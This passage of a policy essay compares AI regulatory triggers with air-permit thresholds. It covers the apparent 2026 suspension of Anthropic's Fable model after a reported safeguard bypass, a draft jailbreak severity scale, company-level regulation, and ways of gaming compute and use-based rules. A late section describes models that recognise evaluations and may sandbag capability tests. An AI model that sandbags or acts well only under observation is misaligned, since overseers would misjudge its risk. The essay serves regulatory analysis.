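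The figures are shaky. The $500 billion estimate could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors without measurements. They also left out how the same model helps defenders. If defenders used AI to offset three quarters of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The comparison with $1 billion is also harsher than it looks, because California's figure refers to a single incident, while nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from many smaller crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only to give a sense of scale. A regulator can use their method to work out what a limit would have to achieve, but nobody has yet measured whether any developer's limits achieve it.

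### One model released as two products

In June 2026 the US government had to decide whether to trust limits like these, and it had no written test for making that decision. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks. The two products shared one underlying model. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it gave them different names because their safeguards differed.

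Fable came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When they detected a dangerous request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. More than 95 percent of sessions never triggered them, so the limit hardly affected most users, much like the generous cap on the forty generators. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief trial. Mythos had no hacking filter, but Anthropic decided who could use it. Anthropic also planned a third version for biologists, with the biology filter removed and the hacking filter still on.

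On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have an export license to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either product anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the order: a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both products for everyone.

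The government didn't publish the letter or its reasons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pieced together each side's account. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety.

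Anthropic replied the same evening that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It argued that if a bypass like this justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company gave the same tasks to a range of less capable models, and that all of them could match the most serious result of the bypass, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw.

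On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos to return for a list of approved organizations, after determining that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline until he lifted the whole order on June 30. In return, Anthropic promised to find and deal with security risks itself, help write standards for later models and tell the government about any malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

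By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had suspended Fable over safeguards that its own experts rated highly.

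### What the government was judging

In Fable's case, the government seems to have judged the model on its potential because it didn't trust the limit. It put Fable under the same restriction as Mythos, although the two differed only in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's evidence was that much weaker models could do everything the bypass had unlocked, so officials were presumably worried about what else might get through. Rozenshtein similarly argued that the legal case for banning all foreign access depended on whether Anthropic's filters worked. An air agency reasons the same way when it disregards a limit it can't rely on and assesses a plant as if it ran at full capacity.

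The order in which the products returned also supports this reading. Mythos, which had no hacking filter, came back before Fable, which had one. Officials appear to have trusted a list of named organizations sooner than a filter. They could read and amend the list, but they could judge the filter only from test results.

Distrust of the filter explains only part of the order. Commerce restricted Mythos even though only a small group of trusted users had access to it from the start. The order applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Politics may have played a part. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But on the day Mythos returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners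 at the government's request.

### What a written test would have changed

During the suspension, nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had to do to end it. According to people familiar with the talks, officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns (Bloomberg, carried by Fortune, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called on Commerce to publish the nature of the threat and the steps that would remove it. The only formal process in place, under a June 2 executive order, was voluntary.

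A written test would have had to define in advance which failures of a safeguard matter. Anthropic published a draft scale for this soon after Fable's return. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do is automatically rated level 0.

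The June bypass would have been at or near level 0 if Anthropic's account of the facts was right, and much higher if Sacks's was. With an agreed scale, CAISI could have tested who was right by giving the same tasks to older models, and the government might have had no reason to suspend anything. But a strict test could also have hurt Anthropic, because a regulator that counted the UK institute's progress toward a universal jailbreak as a failure would have delayed Fable's launch.

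The draft has two weaknesses. Anthropic is writing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, several of which sell AI models themselves. The draft also measures each jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect it. This makes sense for one known flaw, but if hacking ability in general is scored the same way, a bypass of the same power will score lower each year as ordinary models improve. Every developer's safeguards could then get weaker without anyone breaking a rule. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a certain date.

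A permit could also have set rules for the time between finding a weakness and fixing it. According to Sacks, the choice in June was to fix the model or pull it. Under a permit, Anthropic might instead have had to send every request about computer security to the weaker model for two weeks, or limit Fable to customers whose identity it had verified, and most users would have noticed little.

The full suspension harmed more than Anthropic's sales. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that foreign customers learned from it not to depend on American models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that anyone could download it across any border. Z.ai can't have built the model overnight, so the order probably influenced the advertising more than the release.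 Still, any customers who switched moved from a model with contested limits to one whose limits they could remove.

The terms that ended the suspension would not pass EPA's test for practical enforceability. Anthropic's promise to address security risks had no published measure or deadline, so an inspector would have trouble showing that the company had broken it. According to its announcement, Anthropic has since retrained Fable's biology filter to let through more harmless questions, after consulting experts inside and outside the company. The change may well have been an improvement, but under a permit that counted the filter as an operating limit, Anthropic would have needed the regulator's agreement first.

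## The case for regulating the developer

A permit that takes Fable's filter into account would cover only one product, but some of the worst things that could happen at an AI company don't involve a product. A thief could copy an unpublished training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that protect the company's models. The maker of the invoice model may also have a stronger model that only its own staff use. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that laws on frontier AI should therefore cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses.

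They meant this only for the most advanced systems, which they thought five to ten American firms could build. They left hiring software and face recognition to other laws and accepted that some rules on models and uses would remain. But whether a company faced the frontier rules would depend on a fact about the company itself, and many of the duties would concern how it runs its business.

### Why the company

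A developer is easier to identify than the amount of computation that went into its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a compute threshold leaves open. Does the computation used to produce synthetic training data count? If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, does the lost computation count? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all that use count as training? Each state could answer differently, so the same model might face strict rules in one state and none in another.

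A capability test avoids these questions but creates a worse problem. If finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under strict rules, the developer has a reason not to look for one. This matters because governments depend heavily on developers' own tests. A company regulated because of its size gains nothing by avoiding the tests, since it faces the rules either way. Air law mostly avoids this problem because a permit writer can calculate a plant's potential emissions from its design, whether or not the owner wants to know them.

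Rules on use are also weak because the people who use a model usually can't tell whether it is deceiving them, and they may be its victims. A law that held users responsible for a model that blackmailed them would make little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think such rules cover too much. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill broader than the law now in force, and say it might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

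Their main precedent is finance. American regulators supervise many banks and insurers as companies, since financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a sound product risky. Drug regulators approve each product separately, which works because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Fable was more like a financial product. Its risk changed when researchers found a way around the safeguards and again when Anthropic installed a new classifier, although the underlying model stayed the same.

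### What a covered company would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle on a set of duties, partly because they may disagree about them. The lightest version would make companies disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter one could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for high-stakes decisions. The strictest model they mention is the regulation of nuclear power plants, with operating licenses and continuous inspection.

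The disclosure duty best shows what changes when regulation applies to the company. A developer would regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any big decision likely to make its systems much more capable or add a serious risk.

The case for regulating the developer also applies to models that the company never sells. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. A law that applies only after public release would not cover that model. A law based on the model's own properties might cover it but leave out the other models and the staff that work with it, and the danger could come from the combination. A law with a compute threshold could also miss the danger from hundreds of small models working together,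 each below the threshold.

Regulating the developer also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. Air agencies face the same question when an owner rebuilds an old dryer. A company that reports on everything it has doesn't need an exact answer, though someone must still judge which changes are big enough to report between the regular dates.

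### Spending and revenue tests

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. A legislature could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two. It could also apply the rules to a whole company if any one of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan call that design a sensible intermediate step.

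Research spending also has to be defined. A company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and someone has to decide how much of the chips' cost counts as research. But a company that spends $5 billion is likely to be over the $1 billion threshold however it divides that cost, so most disputes would involve companies close to the threshold.

California already uses a different company test. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained or begun training a model above the state's compute threshold and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish and follow a safety framework.

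Much of that framework concerns the company's conduct. The developer has to explain how it protects unreleased models from theft, how its internal governance works, and how it manages catastrophic risks from models its own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer also sends the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months.

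These duties still don't cover the Claude models below the compute threshold. The duties Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would require Anthropic to report on those models as well.

### Why New York changed its test

New York's legislature first chose a test based on what developers spent. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the original RAISE Act as covering developers that spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended law in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It instead uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

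Most of the reasons given in public were about matching California. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists wanted uniform state laws so that companies would know what to expect, and Hochul praised the result as "a unified benchmark". In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the change as a step toward less "patchwork policy". In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In these statements, neither Hochul nor the industry argued that revenue is a better guide to danger than cost.

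Uniformity helps developers because they can check one definition instead of two. New York gave up some coverage to get it. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese companies generally have lower revenues. The original bill also covered companies that use large models to train smaller ones with similar abilities, a method called distillation. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reports that legislators had included this provision with China's DeepSeek in mind. An anonymous source complained that removing it "let China off the hook."

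Four invented developers show how much depends on the test:

| Developer | California's test, now also New York's | New York's original test | More than $1 billion on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab with a model above 10^26 operations, $5 billion in revenue and $4 billion in research spending | Large | Large | Covered |
| Startup with a model above 10^26, $40 million in revenue, $300 million spent on training compute and $1.2 billion on research | Not large | Large | Covered |
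| Lab that trains all its models from scratch below 10^26, with $3 billion in revenue and $2 billion in research spending | Not large | Not large | Covered |
| Small firm that distills a capable model for $20 million, with $60 million in research spending | Not large | Not large | Not covered |

Revenue is also a late signal. A startup that earns $50 million one year and $2 billion the next doesn't count as large until the year after that, however powerful its models have become. Research spending comes before the model, and a test that includes planned spending can apply before training starts. In this respect, a revenue test is more like counting a plant's past emissions, and a spending test is more like reviewing what its owner plans to build. Revenue does have the advantage that companies already calculate it for their accounts.

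Other legislators have followed California anyway. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that uses the same definition. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as modeled on the laws of California and New York. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would have gone further to exempt small companies. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) points out that, under the draft, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. The startup in the second row would have escaped even the basic duties.

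### Common control in air law

California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates because a company could otherwise put its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. Air law similarly makes common control one of the conditions for counting all the equipment on a site as a single source.

Without this rule, the owner of the forty generators in the earlier example could stay below the 100-ton threshold by dividing them among five companies. At EPA's default of 500 hours a year, each generator could emit 10 tons of nitrogen oxides, or 400 tons for the whole fleet. Each company would have eight generators and potential emissions of 80 tons, though the total from the site would not change. Because one owner controls all five companies on one site, the agency counts the full 400 tons.

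Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts and regulators to treat divided research budgets in much the same way, and they mention the common-control tests in banking law as a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the state's regulator some help with this by requiring a privately held large frontier developer to name every owner of 5 percent or more and update the filing at least every two years.

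The air rule is narrower than California's in one respect, because it groups equipment only within a site. A company with data centers in ten counties, each capped at 95 tons, has ten minor sources, though together they may emit up to 950 tons. Grouping by site is reasonable for a program that protects the air in particular places. The location of an AI company's servers has little to do with who gets hurt, so it makes sense for a law on developers to drop the same-site condition.

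An air agency adds up tons of pollution, which is what it wants to limit, while California adds up revenue from any business, even one unrelated to AI. A frontier lab that belonged to a supermarket chain would count as large, but an independent lab with an identical model and $100 million in sales wouldn't. AI research spending is at least closer to the activity that worries legislators.

### Small firms and open weights

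The main objection to regulating the developer is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Maldonado points out that distillation and other ways of shrinking a model can preserve much of a large model's behavior at a fraction of the cost. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

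Open-weight models strengthen the objection, but how much depends on who publishes them. A large developer's decision to publish its parameters is part of the company's conduct, so a regulator could require tests and disclosure first. If the small firm in the table publishes its parameters, a law based on size never applies. A regulator also can't tell from the firm's budget how many people will run the model.

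Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They argue that such regulation would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, such as skilled deception during training. They admit they have no "very good answer" for systems behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of smaller firms could build the dangerous systems, a second set of rules for companies might cover them. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and probably wouldn't work for long without international agreement. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

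The best case for regulating the developer is that large developers will usually reach a dangerous ability first. If they have to disclose it, everyone else gets some warning before small firms catch up. The warning may be short. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $50 million in a year and $8 million in two, even if computing got no cheaper. Distillation could shorten the warning further. A year or two is enough time to repair a lot of software, but probably not to replace the control systems of a power grid.

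A legislature could also cover a small firm if its model passes a capability threshold, whatever the firm spends. That would bring back the incentive not to test, since a small firm could stay outside the rules by never finding out what its model can do. With an open-weight model, though, the agency can download the parameters and run the tests without the firm's cooperation. It would get the results only after publication, too late to recall the copies but perhaps in time to warn hospitals and utilities and to review the firm's next model before release.

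## Which trigger is harder to game

A small firm that never tests its model can stay outside a capability rule without breaking it. Companies can get around other triggers too, usually by keeping a number just below the threshold, moving their equipment or software into a different legal category, or performing well only during tests.

A company games a trigger when it qualifies for lighter rules without reducing the danger that the stricter rules address. An owner who runs generators less to keep emissions below 100 tons isn't gaming the trigger, because this cuts pollution, which is the law's purpose.

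### Staying just below the line

Wood pellet plants turn trees into fuel for power stations and release VOCs. In 2018 the Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental group, examined permits and emission records for 21 of these plants in the United States. Most were synthetic minor sources whose permits contained only a blanket cap, such as a requirement to emit less than 249 tons of VOCs a year. Three decades earlier, Judge Arraj had refused to count caps like this. Seven plants broke their limits, and four others had permits that did not require necessary pollution controls, according to a summary of the study in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021).

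Some of this was probably ignorance. EPA staff told the inspector general that the industry was new and its emissions weren't well understood. Some permits relied on unproven estimates of emissions from the pellet coolers. After further tests, Louisiana reworked two permits and required the plants to get major-source permits instead.

A blanket cap makes mistakes like these easy to miss. Suppose a plant makes 500,000 tons of pellets a year and its owner assumes that each ton releases 0.9 pounds of VOCs. That comes to 225 tons of VOCs a year, so a cap of 249 looks safe. If the true rate is 2 pounds, the plant emits 500 tons. If the permit included a production limit, an official who learned the true rate could quickly calculate this. If it has only the cap, the permit still shows 249 tons, and someone has to prove that the plant emitted more.

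Data center owners in Texas have come even closer to the threshold. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026), an investigation by a nonprofit newsroom, counted at least 38 data centers that had obtained minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators. More than half estimated their nitrogen oxide emissions just below a level that would have required public input and a fuller review. One in Whitney estimated 249.1 tons against a threshold of 250, and one near San Antonio got permission for 99.8 tons against a threshold of 100.

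Many of the owners must have started from the threshold and worked backward, because estimates based only on engineering wouldn't land so close to it so often. That is legitimate if the permit then restricts how the engines run, as it does for the forty generators capped at 95 tons. University of Houston's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* describes a 2025 letter in which two environmental groups argued that some Texas permits lack such restrictions. According to the letter, these permits capped yearly emissions just below 250 tons but had no rolling totals, no limits on hours and too little monitoring. The letter concerned gas plants that supply the public grid, but data centers use the same kind of permit for their own gas plants.

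Owners can also stay below a threshold by dividing a project. At two campuses in San Antonio, Vantage owns the data centers and their diesel generators, while another company, VoltaGrid, supplies gas power plants built to run them. Each part has its own minor permit. In a formal notice before suing, Sierra Club and Public Citizen (2026) argued that each campus is a single source.

| Campus | Permit limit for diesel generators | Permit limit for gas plant | Sum of the two limits | Potential emissions, as the groups calculate them |
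|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omicron Drive | 99.8 | 49.97 | 149.77 | 3,447 |
| Rogers Road | 99.5 | 38.72 | 138.22 | 2,168 |

*Tons of nitrogen oxides a year.*

The figures closely follow changes in the law. Vantage got its first permits in February 2024, when the local threshold was 100 tons. The threshold fell to 50 tons that July, when EPA classified the area's ozone problem as "serious". VoltaGrid got its first permit in October, for 49.97 tons.

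At Omicron Drive, the limit on the gas engines is more doubtful than the limit on the diesel generators. On the groups' figures, the 86 diesel generators could each run at full power for about 43 hours a year before reaching their limit of 99.8 tons, which is plenty for backup. The gas engines are the main power supply. By the groups' calculations, running them all year would exceed their limit of 49.97 tons unless pollution controls removed about 96.5 percent of the nitrogen oxides, and the groups say the permit doesn't require any controls.

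Whether a data center and its dedicated power plant count as one source is a novel question, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026). Environmental groups filed a suit over data center power plants in San Antonio on September 21, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). The groups say that the two companies describe themselves as partners and that the gas plants exist only to supply the campuses. They also argue that each of the four parts would be a major source even if counted separately. Vantage had answered the notice in July, saying that it was committed to complying with the law and had worked closely with regulators, according to Davies (2026) in *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers*.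 It declined to comment on the legal claims.

A developer can also divide a project over time. In 2024 Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, obtained minor permits for ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. A year later it applied for a major permit to add turbines, and it now wants 41 more. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight that "all of this should have been rolled into one permit". Crusoe said the first ten turbines would provide only backup power. The Texas agency rejected the suggestion that it can't keep up with the industry and attributed its low number of enforcement actions to high compliance.

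An AI developer could do something similar by ending a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. It is hard to tell whether any developer has held a run below 10^25 or 10^26 for this reason. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, but more efficient training could also explain those totals, so they are not evidence of evasion.

Floodlight could find its cluster of near misses because Texas permits are public and give emissions in tons. Training compute totals are much harder to examine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' self-reported figures. None of the three has an independent technical way to check those figures or to detect a developer who avoids a threshold through fine-tuning, distillation or training spread across reporting boundaries. A customer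 can also divide its computing among several cloud providers, each of which keeps records only of its own share, much as forty generators can be divided among five companies.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer stay below a compute threshold while sacrificing less capability than stopping a training run early. The developer has a large model, called the teacher, answer many questions, often showing its working, and then trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce those answers. Because the student learns from finished solutions, it needs much less computation to reach a given level on similar problems.

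The savings follow from two rules of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and generating text takes about two. The example below uses invented but realistic sizes.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Train a teacher with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Train a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 |
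| Have the teacher write 10 billion tokens of answers | 2 × 10^22 |
| Train the student on those answers | 6 × 10^21 |

The teacher is above both the European and the American thresholds. The student's total is about 6.03 × 10^24 operations, which is below both, even if the regulator counts the computation the teacher used to write the answers. Distillation accounts for less than 0.5% of that total. If the student began as another company's open-weight model, it generally wouldn't count as a new model under the EU's guidelines, because the extra training used far less than a third of the computation used to train the original.

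The student won't match the teacher at everything, because it improves most on tasks like those in the answers and may remain weak elsewhere. This should not reassure a regulator much if the answers cover the one skill the regulator worries about. Most developers distill models because small models are cheaper to run, so a student's total may be below the threshold even if nobody planned to avoid the rules.

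A legislature could close the gap by adding the teacher's training to the student's total, which would bring this student to about 1.26 × 10^26. But the rule would also cover a startup that tuned a small model on a few thousand answers from a commercial chatbot. And because AI-written text is now all over the web, a developer might not know how many teachers its model had. New York's original bill had a narrower version that covered only students with abilities similar to the teacher's, but applying it requires a capability test as well as a measure of compute.

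### Changing the category

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data center. The state told the company it didn't need a permit because the turbines were "mobile" (attached to trailers) and "temporary" (running for less than 12 months). In July 2026 the state let 13 of them keep running past that deadline, three of them for up to five months longer, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

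The category makes sense for machines that move from place to place, because they don't pollute one neighborhood for years and a full review could take longer than the job. But putting a turbine on a trailer doesn't change its exhaust. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued xAI in April 2026 over 27 turbines that could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, the NAACP's lawyers. That is almost seven times the 250-ton threshold.

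xAI maintains that the turbines are temporary mobile units and exempt from the rules for stationary sources. On October 30 a federal judge rejected that argument and let the case continue, as Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports. The judge was ruling on xAI's request to dismiss the suit, so the court hasn't yet decided whether the company broke the law.

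Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's summary of a January rule, explains that a temporary turbine may now stay for just under 24 months and that an owner can't replace it with another temporary turbine to avoid permitting. Without that condition, an owner could run a permanent power plant by replacing one temporary turbine with another. EPA also suggested that it might later classify portable turbines as mobile sources. That could make permitting easier to avoid, because the turbines would no longer count toward the site's total, though they would have to meet emission standards at the factory. A company can't reclassify its turbines itself, but it can lobby EPA to do so.

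Whether a generator counts as "backup" also depends on how it is used after the permit is issued. Vantage reported about 22 tons of nitrogen oxides from its Rogers Road generators for 2025, before the gas plant there was running. Sierra Club and Public Citizen infer that the company was using backup generators as its main power supply, which its permit forbids.

Timing can also change a project's category. In April 2026, Virginia passed a law requiring cleaner generators at new and expanding data centers, but only for applications made from July 1. Developers filed 19 applications in time for the old standards, nearly two thirds of them in the last two weeks of June, according to *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law*, an article from Oil & Gas Watch, a news site run by the Environmental Integrity Project. The new standards would have cut the generators' nitrogen oxide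 emissions by more than half. Google applied on June 30 for one building of a campus that could have four, so generators for the other three will have to meet the new standards.

The Virginia applicants broke no rule. The legislature chose to exempt projects already in the queue, which protects people who spent money relying on the old law, and a gap of almost three months gave everyone else time to join the queue. The EU has given AI vendors a much longer gap, until December 2027, so a vendor with a half-finished hiring tool for private employers has a good reason to release it the month before.

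Changing category is even easier with software, because a use-based rule often depends on how the vendor describes the product. Under Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, for example, a vendor decides for itself whether a system in a sensitive field does only a minor or preparatory task and so isn't high-risk.

Suppose a vendor sells courts a tool that reads the case file, finds similar rulings and drafts an opinion. The tool is high-risk if the vendor advertises it as helping judges apply the law to the facts. If the vendor calls the same software a drafting aid that prepares material for a judge's review, the vendor has an argument for the exemption. A judge with forty cases waiting may sign the draft under either description.

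The Act has some protection against this. It requires registration, bars exemptions for systems that profile people, and lets authorities reclassify a system and fine a vendor that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties. But the vendor classifies its own product first, and an official has to notice the entry in the EU database before anyone questions it. There is no data yet on how often vendors claim the exemption too broadly, because the high-risk duties haven't begun.

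A vendor that relabels its product loses customers if officials read its advertising, because once it tells regulators the product isn't for hiring, it can't easily tell employers that it is. This deterrent fails when customers already know what the product can do, since the vendor no longer needs to mention it.

### Behaving well only when tested

The best-known case of this comes from the rules for cars, which are separate from plant permits. In September 2015 EPA accused Volkswagen of equipping nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as steering, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back in normal driving, when the cars released up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

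Regulators had tested these models and passed them, and more tests in the same laboratory would only have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by as much as 35 times. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

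AI testers face a similar problem, though it may involve no fraud. Developers and outside testers have found that recent models show signs of recognizing when they are being evaluated, and some write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote deliberately, a model can learn to tell tests from ordinary requests during training without anyone intending it, so its developer may be as misled as the regulator.

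A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently, but if it does, the effect on the result depends on what is being tested. A test of conduct, such as whether a model follows its instructions when nobody seems to be watching, will give too favorable a result if the model behaves better under observation. A test of capability will give too low a result if the model withholds effort, which researchers call sandbagging. A capability threshold is based on the most a model can do, so sandbagging could put a dangerous model in the class with lighter rules.

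The earlier example of novices attempting a simulated biological attack shows how large the error could be. Suppose 5 percent succeed without the model and 20 percent would succeed with its full help, a true uplift of 15 points. If the model recognizes the test in 60 percent of sessions and gives no useful help in those, the measured success rate is

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

The measured uplift is 6 points, so a model that should have crossed a 10-point threshold falls below it. Recruiting more novices would reduce random error, but this error lowers every result, so the regulator would become more confident in an estimate that is still too low.

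A developer could also deliberately produce a low score by giving testers little time or choosing easy tasks. This is easier than Volkswagen's scheme and harder to prove, because a developer that tests badly leaves no incriminating software behind. Driving the cars eventually exposed their real emissions, but a regulator can't wait for real-world use to show whether a model can help with a biological attack.

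Compute and spending thresholds avoid this problem, since neither the number of operations in a training run nor the amount spent depends on what the model does in a test. The criteria for who is covered by use-based rules also avoid it, but any required tests of accuracy or bias do not, since a hiring tool could treat obviously artificial applicants more evenly than real ones.

### What evasion costs and who would notice

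| Trigger | Likely way around it | Cost to the company | Who could notice | Does the danger fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential emissions, with a limit on hours | Run the plant less | Lost output | An inspector with the hour meters | Yes |
| Potential emissions, with only a cap in tons | Assume a low emission rate | Almost none | Someone who tests the exhaust | No |
| Training compute | Distill a larger model | Often a saving | Mainly the developer and its suppliers | Not necessarily |
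| Tested capability | Test weakly | Low, unless someone finds out | Independent testers with good access | No |
| Intended purpose | Rewrite the advertising and instructions | Some lost sales | Customers, rivals and affected people | Only if customers stop the risky use |
| Company spending | Spend less or divide the company | Slower research | Auditors and investors | Partly |

In the first row, the company gets lighter rules by doing something the public wants. A plant that runs half as many hours emits about half as much, so even an owner who cares only about avoiding the major-source permit makes the air cleaner. Compute thresholds have no such effect, because developers already want to train with less computation to save money, and a model that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computation is just as dangerous and easier for others to copy.

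A capability test is the AI trigger most like the air permit threshold, which a plant can stay under by accepting a binding limit on its emissions. If a developer removes enough dangerous biological knowledge from a model to pass a well-run test, the model is safer. But a developer can also pass by testing badly, which is much cheaper. How hard a capability trigger is to game therefore depends mostly on who runs the tests.

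Outsiders have also caught much of the suspected gaming in air permitting. Private groups brought the Southaven and San Antonio cases after state agencies had accepted the companies' classifications. They could because permits are public, the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue, and turbines are hard to hide. In Southaven, a drone with a thermal camera filmed turbines running. Earthjustice reports that the Justice Department tried to end the Southaven suit and the judge refused.

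Someone who suspects that a model is a distilled copy, or that its developer ran an easy test, has nothing like the drone to check with. Use is easier to see, because a rejected applicant or a competing vendor may notice that a "drafting aid" is making decisions. Even if they do, only the state attorney general can enforce the new AI laws in Colorado and Texas.

Company spending is probably the hardest trigger for a large developer to game. A lab that spends $5 billion a year on research would have to give up most of that work, or hide it from its auditors and investors, to get below a $1 billion threshold. A company that spends $1.1 billion, though, might only have to move some costs into another budget.

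## How air regulators check operating limits

An inspector who visits a plant once every few years cannot measure what it emitted between visits. The inspector has to work out, mostly from the plant's own records, whether it kept to its operating limits during that time. This is possible only if the permit required the plant to keep the right records.

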